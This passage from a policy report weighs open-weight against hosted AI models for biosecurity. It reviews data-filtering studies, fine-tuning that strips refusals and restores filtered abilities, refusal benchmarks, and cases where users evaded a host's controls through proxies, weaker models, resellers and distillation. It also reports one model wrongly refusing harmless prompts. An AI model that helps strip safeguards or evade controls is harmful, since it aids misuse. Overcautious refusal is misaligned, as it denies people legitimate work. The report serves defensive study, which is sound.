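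*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that outside researchers later restored part of the missing ability. They measured the improvement on prediction tasks, which is a long way from designing a working virus. Still, they had tested what other people could turn the model into, which matters at least as much for an open-weight model as what it can do at release. The makers' published tests had measured only its abilities at release.

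Public scrutiny led to a report of the problem, but not to a fix. A year after release, people had downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from one website and more than 88,000 times from another, and had downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times. Some of these will be repeat downloads, but the developers have no way to find every copy. If they published a better-protected version, the old copies would still work.

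Software makers can't force everyone to update either, but people usually install a security patch because the flaw puts their own computer at risk. A safeguard on a biological model protects everyone else from the user, so anyone who wants the ability it blocks has a good reason to keep the old version. The careful users who do update were not the source of the risk. With hosted access, the host could have changed the safeguard for all users at once.

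The outside work on Evo 2 was still useful, and such work is rare. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, complain that the few developers who protect their biological models usually improvise, and that no outsider checks whether the protection works. The Evo 2 result showed the makers of future models that leaving out data may give less protection than their own tests suggest. They can best act on this before their next release. The result also gave governments and DNA suppliers a reason not to rely on this safeguard. It could encourage someone to try to undo the safeguard, although specialists already thought it plausible that the missing data mattered.

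### How testers limit what they reveal

Any report of a biological flaw can be an information hazard, because the evidence that convinces a sceptic may also help an attacker. Demonstrating the danger in a laboratory can increase that risk. Millett therefore advises testers to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. The protein study is a good example, because it got an answer by using harmless stand-ins.

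The screening study's researchers asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to publish. Some wanted everything in the open so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold more. Microsoft therefore set up managed access with IBBIS. The published paper describes the problem and the results, and IBBIS keeps the sensitive data and code in tiers according to how hazardous they are.

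Researchers who want access must give their name, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen. Microsoft also funded an endowment to keep the system running and made plans for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally approve such an arrangement.

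Other researchers use simpler versions. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) keeps its code and data private and offers them to "appropriate individuals" who make a reasonable request and pass a review. This arrangement costs much less than an endowed committee, but the paper names no outside body to decide who is appropriate, so a critic who suspects a mistake may have to ask the people who made it for access. The IBBIS system partly avoids this problem by giving the decision to a separate organisation, though scientists without a well-known employer may still find it harder to qualify.

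AI companies face the same difficulty when they report biological tests of their own models. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profit groups. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A developer that follows STREAM explains what a test measures and why that matters for a real threat, how the testers ran and graded it, how people scored on the same questions, and how the results affected the company's decision.

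A company can disclose most of this without publishing the questions. Readers can then spot some common weaknesses, such as a test that was too easy or had no human scores for comparison. But someone has to see the questions themselves to judge whether they were any good.

### Scrutiny by chosen outsiders

Companies can show selected outside testers what they would not show the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that these testers can confirm a company's safety claims and find problems it has missed. How much they find depends on what they can see and what they are allowed to say afterwards.

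In June 2026, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw written reasoning. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of its report. Readers can trust that METR saw a great deal, but they cannot know what it would have written without the approval step.

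METR also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence, and it published its original review alongside the updated one. It expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated review. The review dealt with whether AI could automate AI research, but the method would suit a biological risk report just as well.

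An evaluator who could publish without the company's approval would be more independent than METR was in June. One who worked inside the company might also notice problems that no outside test would reveal, such as a worrying result that never reached the public report. But the company would still choose its evaluators, and an organisation that values its access may hesitate to embarrass the company. There is no evidence that METR has held back criticism, though the incentive to do so gets stronger as access becomes more valuable.

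Finding evaluators with the right expertise is a separate problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and a biological evaluation needs other skills. Trump and colleagues note that the people who understand biological risk are scattered across universities, hospitals, public-health laboratories and DNA suppliers in many countries. A company that picks a few trusted partners will miss most of them.

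### What the public adds

The strongest reason for wider scrutiny is that uninvited testers investigate questions that nobody commissioned. The makers of Evo 2 tested their safeguard in good faith, but other researchers showed how well it survived changes to the model. The MIT test of DNA suppliers was open to criticism, but it got the industry to defend its practices in public. Uninvited testers can also be blunt because they don't risk losing special access.

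The public can also put pressure on whoever has to fix a flaw. A confidential report gives a company time, and some companies will waste it. In software, publishing flaws made companies patch them faster. Nobody has measured this effect in biology, and public pressure cannot help when no patch is possible.

Vetted experts are better placed to handle the dangerous details, but little of what the public needs to know requires those details. Trump and colleagues suggest that when developers hold back a biological model, they should publish what kind of ability caused concern, how the evaluators tested it, what conflicts of interest the evaluators had, and which defences changed as a result. Outsiders could then judge whether the secrecy had achieved anything.

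Publishing flaws can involve a trade-off. In their 2026 follow-up, Wittmann and colleagues identify the makers of the four screening tools only by number. This stops an attacker from picking out the weakest tool, but DNA suppliers also can't use the paper to choose the best one, and the maker of the weakest faces no public pressure to improve it.

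## Defensive research that open models make possible

Defenders can use open models in their research as well as examine them for weaknesses. Scientists can search for treatments with a protein-design tool, or use a language model's weights to test ways of making such models safer. The strength of this argument for open release depends on whether the research requires the weights and how much the same release helps attackers.

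### Treatments and vaccines

*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners et al., 2026) reviews defensive uses of designed proteins. Its most advanced example is SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine that scientists designed partly by computer. South Korea and the UK approved it, and the World Health Organization listed it for emergency use in 2023. Other groups have designed small proteins that bind to influenza viruses or to the virus that causes Covid, which could lead to new treatments. SKYCovione shows that designed proteins can reach patients, but its designers used an older generation of software, so it is weak evidence for the value of today's AI models.

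Newer tools have produced promising laboratory results. NTI reports that researchers used RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, to make proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody medicines. The open-source RFdiffusion3 is about ten times faster than the previous version. But tight binding is only an early step, because a medicine must also be safe and last long enough in the body. Brackmann and colleagues note that the digestive system usually breaks down protein drugs, so most patients receive them through a vein.

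The AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria are further from use in patients. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that they might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. So far, scientists have shown that some of the designs work against *E. coli* in a laboratory.

For much of this work, scientists need the designs a tool produces rather than its weights, so a hosted version could serve them. A hosted version would be less convenient for anyone who wants to adapt the tool to an unusual problem. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, people commonly fine-tune biological models. A host would have to allow this and check what each user was adding.

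### Detection and screening

Some detection work needs access to a model's weights. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* describes a very simple classifier that recognises DNA linked to antibiotic resistance using only Evo 2's internal activity as the model processes DNA from mixed samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the simplest version scored 0.888 and a slightly more complex one scored 0.977.

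This was a hackathon project, and its makers propose it as a first check that needs few resources rather than a finished detector. The signal was weak in AI-generated DNA, although nobody had established what that DNA did. Still, an outside team could attempt the work without asking Evo 2's developers for anything.

Health agencies already have programmes that could use better detection. In one, the UK Health Security Agency analyses genetic material from samples to find and track emerging pathogens, without needing to know in advance which pathogen to look for. Gavi notes that the agency did not build the programme specifically to find AI-designed viruses.

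The patch that Microsoft's scientists and their partners distributed is the clearest example in DNA screening of defensive work that suppliers have adopted. Brackmann and colleagues suggest a further check for orders that resemble nothing familiar, in which software would predict the protein's shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. This could catch designs that sequence comparison misses, but it takes far more computing power and might slow down orders.

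Laboratories would face a similar problem if a designed toxin were released, because many of their tests detect only proteins that resemble known ones. Tests of what a protein does depend less on this resemblance. Rosetta Commons says researchers are working with international organisations on ways to identify unknown AI-designed proteins in physical samples.

### Deep Ignorance

Research on safeguards has the strongest case for access to model weights, because testing whether a safeguard survives retraining requires retraining the model. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a model resists misuse better if it never learns the dangerous material.

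A team from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained one on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents that seemed to concern dual-use biology.

To find these documents, they drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

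The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

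The team then retrained the models on text related to biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards the team had added after training for comparison.

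A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

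That argument is weaker if the model understands the text better than the person does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows a subject may also make better use of what it finds. The paper reports no known direct test of this in large models, and no known defence against it that survives retraining.

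O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, because the question sets and documents they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also weak for their size, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to a leading model.

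### What later studies found

Work in 2026 supports the finding that filtering is selective and outlasts safeguards that developers add later. It also shows that a determined person could undo the filtering with few resources.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern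 are far larger.

Filtering removes text on a subject but doesn't train the model to perform badly on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also adjusted the model at intervals during training to predict some of the removed medical text worse. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much retraining as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. Their smallest model needed three times as much.

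In absolute terms, the larger model still recovered after about 2 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of its original training text. This figure is not comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model.

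They also ran their own experiment, training protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the gap grew with model size. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that excluding data was similarly weak protection for the genomic model Evo 2, because fine-tuning could in some cases quickly restore the excluded knowledge.

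If computing is this cheap, the remaining obstacles are data and skill. Hazardous text may be hard to collect, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. Restricting data on the most dangerous virus families could still help, because Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one family from the others. Skill may become less of an obstacle too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that a developer has filtered out.

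### Which weights researchers need

O'Brien and colleagues published their models but kept the removed text private, and other researchers have since built on the models. *Bergson* (2026), for example, describes software that traces a model's abilities back to its training text. Its developers retrained a *Deep Ignorance* model on text related to biosecurity and identified the words it had learned most from. Removing those words damaged its performance 21 times as much as removing words at random, which suggests that future filters could be more precise. The usual kind of hosted access would not have allowed this experiment.

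However, all the filtering studies except the one on Evo 2 trained their own models, most of them small. They depended on open data and code and enough computing power, rather than on a company releasing its best model. This makes a good case for publishing research models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a weaker one for publishing the most capable models.

O'Brien and colleagues want larger and more capable test models because safeguards may behave differently in them. An AI company could provide some of what they need by letting outside researchers retrain a closed model on the company's own computers, but the company would decide which researchers could do so.

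### Laboratories with little money

Restrictions on open models may do the most harm to scientists with the fewest alternatives. Rosetta Commons reports a concern that badly designed safeguards would hold back researchers in poorly funded settings, who rely on open software to study and fight disease. Rich laboratories can pay for a commercial service or train their own models.

Gavi's article describes countries' unequal preparedness as one of the biggest weaknesses in global biosecurity, because biological threats cross borders. A tool that helps a poorly equipped country identify an outbreak sooner would therefore also protect its neighbours.

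Evidence on who benefits from open models is limited. A general restriction on biological models would certainly affect the university scientists who build most of them, but that does not show how many of the models' users are poor or what those users would do without open tools. Evo 2's download counts don't show this either, since a download may come from a well-funded company or a public hospital. A survey of laboratories in poorer countries would be more useful.

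The benefit of open models also depends on their size. Biological models are usually much smaller than leading language models, so more laboratories can run them. A laboratory that cannot afford the computers to run a very large model gains little from downloading it and may be better off with hosted access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for clear, consistent criteria and easy-to-use services to make access fairer. Whether a small, little-known laboratory would be granted access in practice is still unclear.

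### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Some scientists argue that biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same software can help make antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Rosetta Commons reports this argument but offers no measurement to support it. The claim may well be right about how people use the tools, since nearly all of them are doing legitimate research, but one successful attack could outweigh a great deal of useful work.

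Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* explains that four of the five basic differences RAND identified between the two sides favour attackers. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while people are still making and distributing vaccines. Producing a small amount of something dangerous costs far less than producing billions of vaccine doses. Defenders also have to prepare for many threats, because more than 1,500 known pathogens infect people.

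These differences suggest that an equal improvement in design would not lead to equal results, though they existed before AI and do not show which side AI helps more. Faster design shortens only one part of making a vaccine, and trials, approval and manufacturing still take time. The World Health Organization did not list SKYCovione until the fourth year of the pandemic. Attackers face delays too, but they do not need a regulator's approval or a factory that can supply whole countries.

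Researchers have measured how tightly some designed proteins bind, how well a simple classifier spots resistance genes, and what share of redesigned proteins the patched screening tools catch. They also know roughly what it costs an attacker to undo a filter. These measurements can't be used to estimate how many outbreaks open models would prevent or cause. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links changes in a protein model's scores to biological risk.

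Because defences take so long to build, one compromise is to give defenders a model before publishing it. A few months might be enough for makers of screening software to test their tools and issue an update, but it would not be enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine or to build a surveillance network in a country that has none. If a release is safe only once such defences exist, it could be delayed for years.

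Defenders might not need a public release if developers can give vetted users a fuller version of the model. This has been expensive because each version needed its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a single model with removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Switching off a part removed most of the matching ability and left other abilities largely intact. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data.

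With such a model, a host could give virology help to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. A developer could also publish the model without its virology part. However, Roland and colleagues tested this protection against only a small amount of retraining, and they expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing ability.

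## What developers lose control of when they release model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse requests, log use, close accounts, improve safeguards or withdraw the model on copies that others run. How much this matters depends on how well companies that host models use these controls and how easily users get around them.

### Refusing requests

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of new biotechnology, built a test called BioTIER to measure how AI models respond to dangerous questions about biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide the prompts into three sets:

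- 249 prompts seek the most hazardous knowledge, which models should not give to the public.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, although some touch on risky subjects, and models should answer all of them.

SecureBio ran each prompt 10 times on each of 52 models from 10 developers. On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model. The open-weight model with the highest refusal rate was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 47.1%.

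Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to a dangerous subject.

Hosting alone does not explain the gap between open and hosted models, because some hosts made little use of their ability to refuse requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of the dangerous prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused about 11% to 26%.

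Open-weight developers have also improved since SecureBio ran its test. The American company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refused 64.6% of the same prompts. Reflection used different AI graders, so the figure is not strictly comparable, but it suggests that the best open-weight model now refuses more than half of them. But Beam learned these refusals in training, so anyone who downloads it can try to remove them with further training.

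Someone refused by one model can also try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even strong safeguards on hosted models give little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

That argument is persuasive for any question an open model can answer correctly. But BioTIER records whether a model gave a substantive answer, even if that answer is wrong or useless. A hosted model's refusals still protect any information it could provide that open models can't. The test also leaves out attempts to bypass refusals, so a high refusal rate does not show that a safeguard would hold against a persistent user.

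### Changing safeguards after launch

SecureBio tested four leading hosted models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. Three of the four models behaved very differently in the second test.

| Hosted model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
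| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini changed the most. In May, none of its refusals came from the service around the model, but by July nearly all of them did. It still answered almost as many harmless prompts as before, so Google had strengthened the safeguard for every user with little disruption to ordinary science.

Grok and GPT-5.5 became more likely to answer dangerous prompts over the same period. A host can loosen or tighten a safeguard without announcing it, and SecureBio found these changes because it repeated its test. A downloaded model stays the same until its user alters it. That makes it easier to study, but any weakness it had at release remains in every copy.

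BioTIER also exposed a weakness that most developers share. On one topic, which SecureBio does not name publicly, most of the 52 models answered every prompt, and the four strictest, all Anthropic's, answered up to 83%. A company that hosts its model can close such a gap for all users at once, which the makers of Evo 2 could not do after releasing its weights.

### Seeing how people use a model

Hosts rarely publish what they learn from their users' activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is an exception. It covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

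The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier (a program that checks for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had also arranged to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

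In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. SecureBio's results fit this account. Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the dangerous prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while Anthropic's most protected models refused more than 90%. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help.

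In the third case, a reseller passed on requests from more than a dozen customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block the application because it focused on weakening a virus.

In the last two cases, researchers used computers to design venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and they let most of this specialist research on new compounds proceed. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

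Anthropic could connect these events because it had several kinds of information. A blocked request led it to the platform in the first case, and login records tied the reseller to a group of accounts it had already banned. The developer of an open model gets none of this information from people who run the model privately. In a separate case involving military software, Anthropic found that a user was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the user's requests to Claude, but no host could have monitored the private model that way.

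Hosted access does not guarantee useful records. Some services promise not to keep copies of their customers' requests, and the platform in the first case used such a service to hide what its own customers were doing.

### Why the users' intentions stayed unclear

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help scientists recognise a natural threat or develop a vaccine. The users may not have known the full purpose of their work. Anthropic compares this possibility to the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

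The users' efforts to hide are also hard to interpret. Anyone who uses Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location, whatever their purpose. Asking for vague progress reports looks more suspicious, but a scientist might do so for ordinary reasons, such as protecting unpublished results.

More data may not settle whether someone is developing a weapon. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The logs gave investigators context that a single request lacks, such as who would carry out the research. That context was enough to justify a closer look and to ban accounts for breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but not to prove that anyone was developing a weapon.

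Outsiders cannot check these judgements. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. It also sells hosted access, so it has an interest in showing that hosting makes misuse visible. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that the company did not present the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. Anthropic concluded that scientists linked to certain states routinely get round its controls.

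### When users get round the controls

That conclusion lets advocates of open weights point out that hosting a model does not guarantee control over who uses it. Anthropic was supposed to keep all of these users out, and all of them got in. After it banned the accounts in the first case, the platform's operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through other companies' services, and the research on the mosquito-borne virus went on.

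The controls still had some effect. In the bird flu case, they kept the researcher on weaker models for weeks. Anthropic also retired Sonnet 4 during that time, and the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, which refuses more. If Sonnet 4 had been open-weight, the researcher could have kept using it indefinitely and removed its remaining refusals. In the first case, the operator's return gave Anthropic a second chance to learn what the platform was doing.

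A fair comparison is therefore between controls that determined people can partly evade and no controls. Evasion takes effort and some technical skill, or money to pay a reseller. These requirements probably stop casual users more often than well-supported scientists. None of the five cases involved a novice, so they provide limited evidence about the people most safeguards are meant to stop.

Hosting a model can also fail to stop other developers from copying its abilities. They can use distillation, a standard technique in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories distilled Claude without permission, often through networks of fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

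Anthropic's research found that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little biology, and that it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Several of the laboratories that Anthropic says distilled Claude publish open weights. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its report does not show how much of their progress came from distillation. But if its account is right, some of the abilities a company withholds by hosting a model instead of releasing its weights can reappear in open models it does not control.

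### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot correct an open model after release, so it has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often an open model, as released, refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead asked how capable gpt-oss-120b could become in biology and hacking if a skilled attacker trained it further.

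OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to train AI models, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played this role by training gpt-oss further, which cut its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while largely preserving its other abilities. Additional training in biology, with access to the web, improved its scores on many biology tests.

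The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biological tests, the altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. On four tests that SecureBio ran, the two models performed about equally on average.

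OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight rivals from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered version was generally the most capable of the group, but on most tests at least one rival already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models without significantly advancing them. OpenAI has said that these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

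OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 was also generous, because OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High threshold.

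Attempts to make open models safer by reducing the biology in their training data have had mixed results. OpenAI cut several biological datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, with no clear effect on the model's biological scores. *Deep Ignorance* had more success by removing suspect documents altogether.

The scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it tests the model that an attacker could make. Also still useful is the warning from Wallace and colleagues that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, which is why they thought developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

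### How far open models have advanced since then

Reflection's report on Beam, published 15 months later, rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Reflection found no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models. OpenAI's comparison group in 2025 included DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, while Reflection's included newer models such as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. A more capable model could therefore now pass a similar test.

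The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes a biology test result for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments. All 13 models scored higher than 33%, which is itself above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 59.3%.

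Open models can therefore answer this kind of question better than a typical specialist. The test's questions are about ordinary biology, and it does not show whether the models can help someone complete an experiment. Reflection tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot released it, without the extra training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so the result is not a worst-case estimate.

Hosted models have also kept improving. On SecureBio's public dashboard of biological tests, the leading models have passed the human-expert baselines, and their scores are still rising.

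Governments have published more about Kimi K3's hacking capabilities than about its biological capabilities. In July, the British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the best hosted models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

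The British institute, AISI, later tested the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 on three new, better-defended simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November.

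According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot had tried to limit these abilities by removing hacking-related data from the model's training, and said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AISI's results are consistent with that modest aim, since hosted models had already reached the same level. But they also show that a developer can remove data on a subject and still publish a model with strong abilities in that subject.

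A developer can also learn how people misuse a model by offering hosted access before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and it allowed a similar interval for K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's bird flu case lasted for weeks, so 11 days may be too short to discover such misuse. Extending the hosted period by a month or two would delay the release of the weights, but the developer could still respond to what it found.

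### What a lag of three or four months is worth

Estimates of how far open models trail hosted ones vary by subject and measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available hosted models on general benchmarks. SecureBio estimates a lag of around four months. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

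None of these figures measures biology specifically. A model can be strong in general and weak in biology, particularly if its developer left out some of the relevant data. SecureBio's dashboard combines its biological scores into a single index, which would be a better basis for estimating the lag in biology.

Anthropic applied strong safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 because the model could plausibly help people who have basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. If open models trail closed ones by roughly four months, an open model of similar general ability would have appeared by about September, and its users could have removed its refusals. It is uncertain whether any current open model gives the same biological help, and testing for it should be a priority.

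As the earlier worked example showed, holding back one model prevents little harm if another developer releases an equally capable one within months. The case for holding back is stronger when leading developers do it consistently. Hosts then control each new level of ability for its first few months, when they can watch for misuse and fix their safeguards. AISI describes this lag as advance notice of when abilities will become available without hosts' protections. Makers of DNA screening software could use that time to update their tools.

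The three- or four-month lag depends partly on whether the leading companies publish their weights. If one of them did, the lag would disappear at once, and developers who had been months behind could build on the release. The lag is therefore not a fixed feature of the technology, and the leading companies can still control how much warning everyone else gets.

### Biological models have few controls to lose

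Developers of specialised biological models never had most of these powers, because they usually publish the models from the start. Without a host between the model and its users, nobody can spot suspicious patterns of use or close an account. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, takes this into account. According to Marshall and colleagues, it assesses tools by their accessibility and technical maturity, as well as their capabilities and potential for misuse.

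Few developers of biological tools add safeguards before release. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at several universities warn that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A university team may lack the money to host a model for years or the staff to investigate its users, but it can still test the model before publication and decide whether to withhold the riskiest data or weights. After publication, any further protection has to come from someone else, such as a DNA supplier that screens its orders.

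## How much AI models help people do dangerous biology

Open weights let anyone remove a model's refusals, but that adds to the danger only if the model then gives useful help. Researchers measure this help with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Results so far range from no detectable benefit in a laboratory to a fourfold improvement on problems solved at a computer.

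### How an uplift study works

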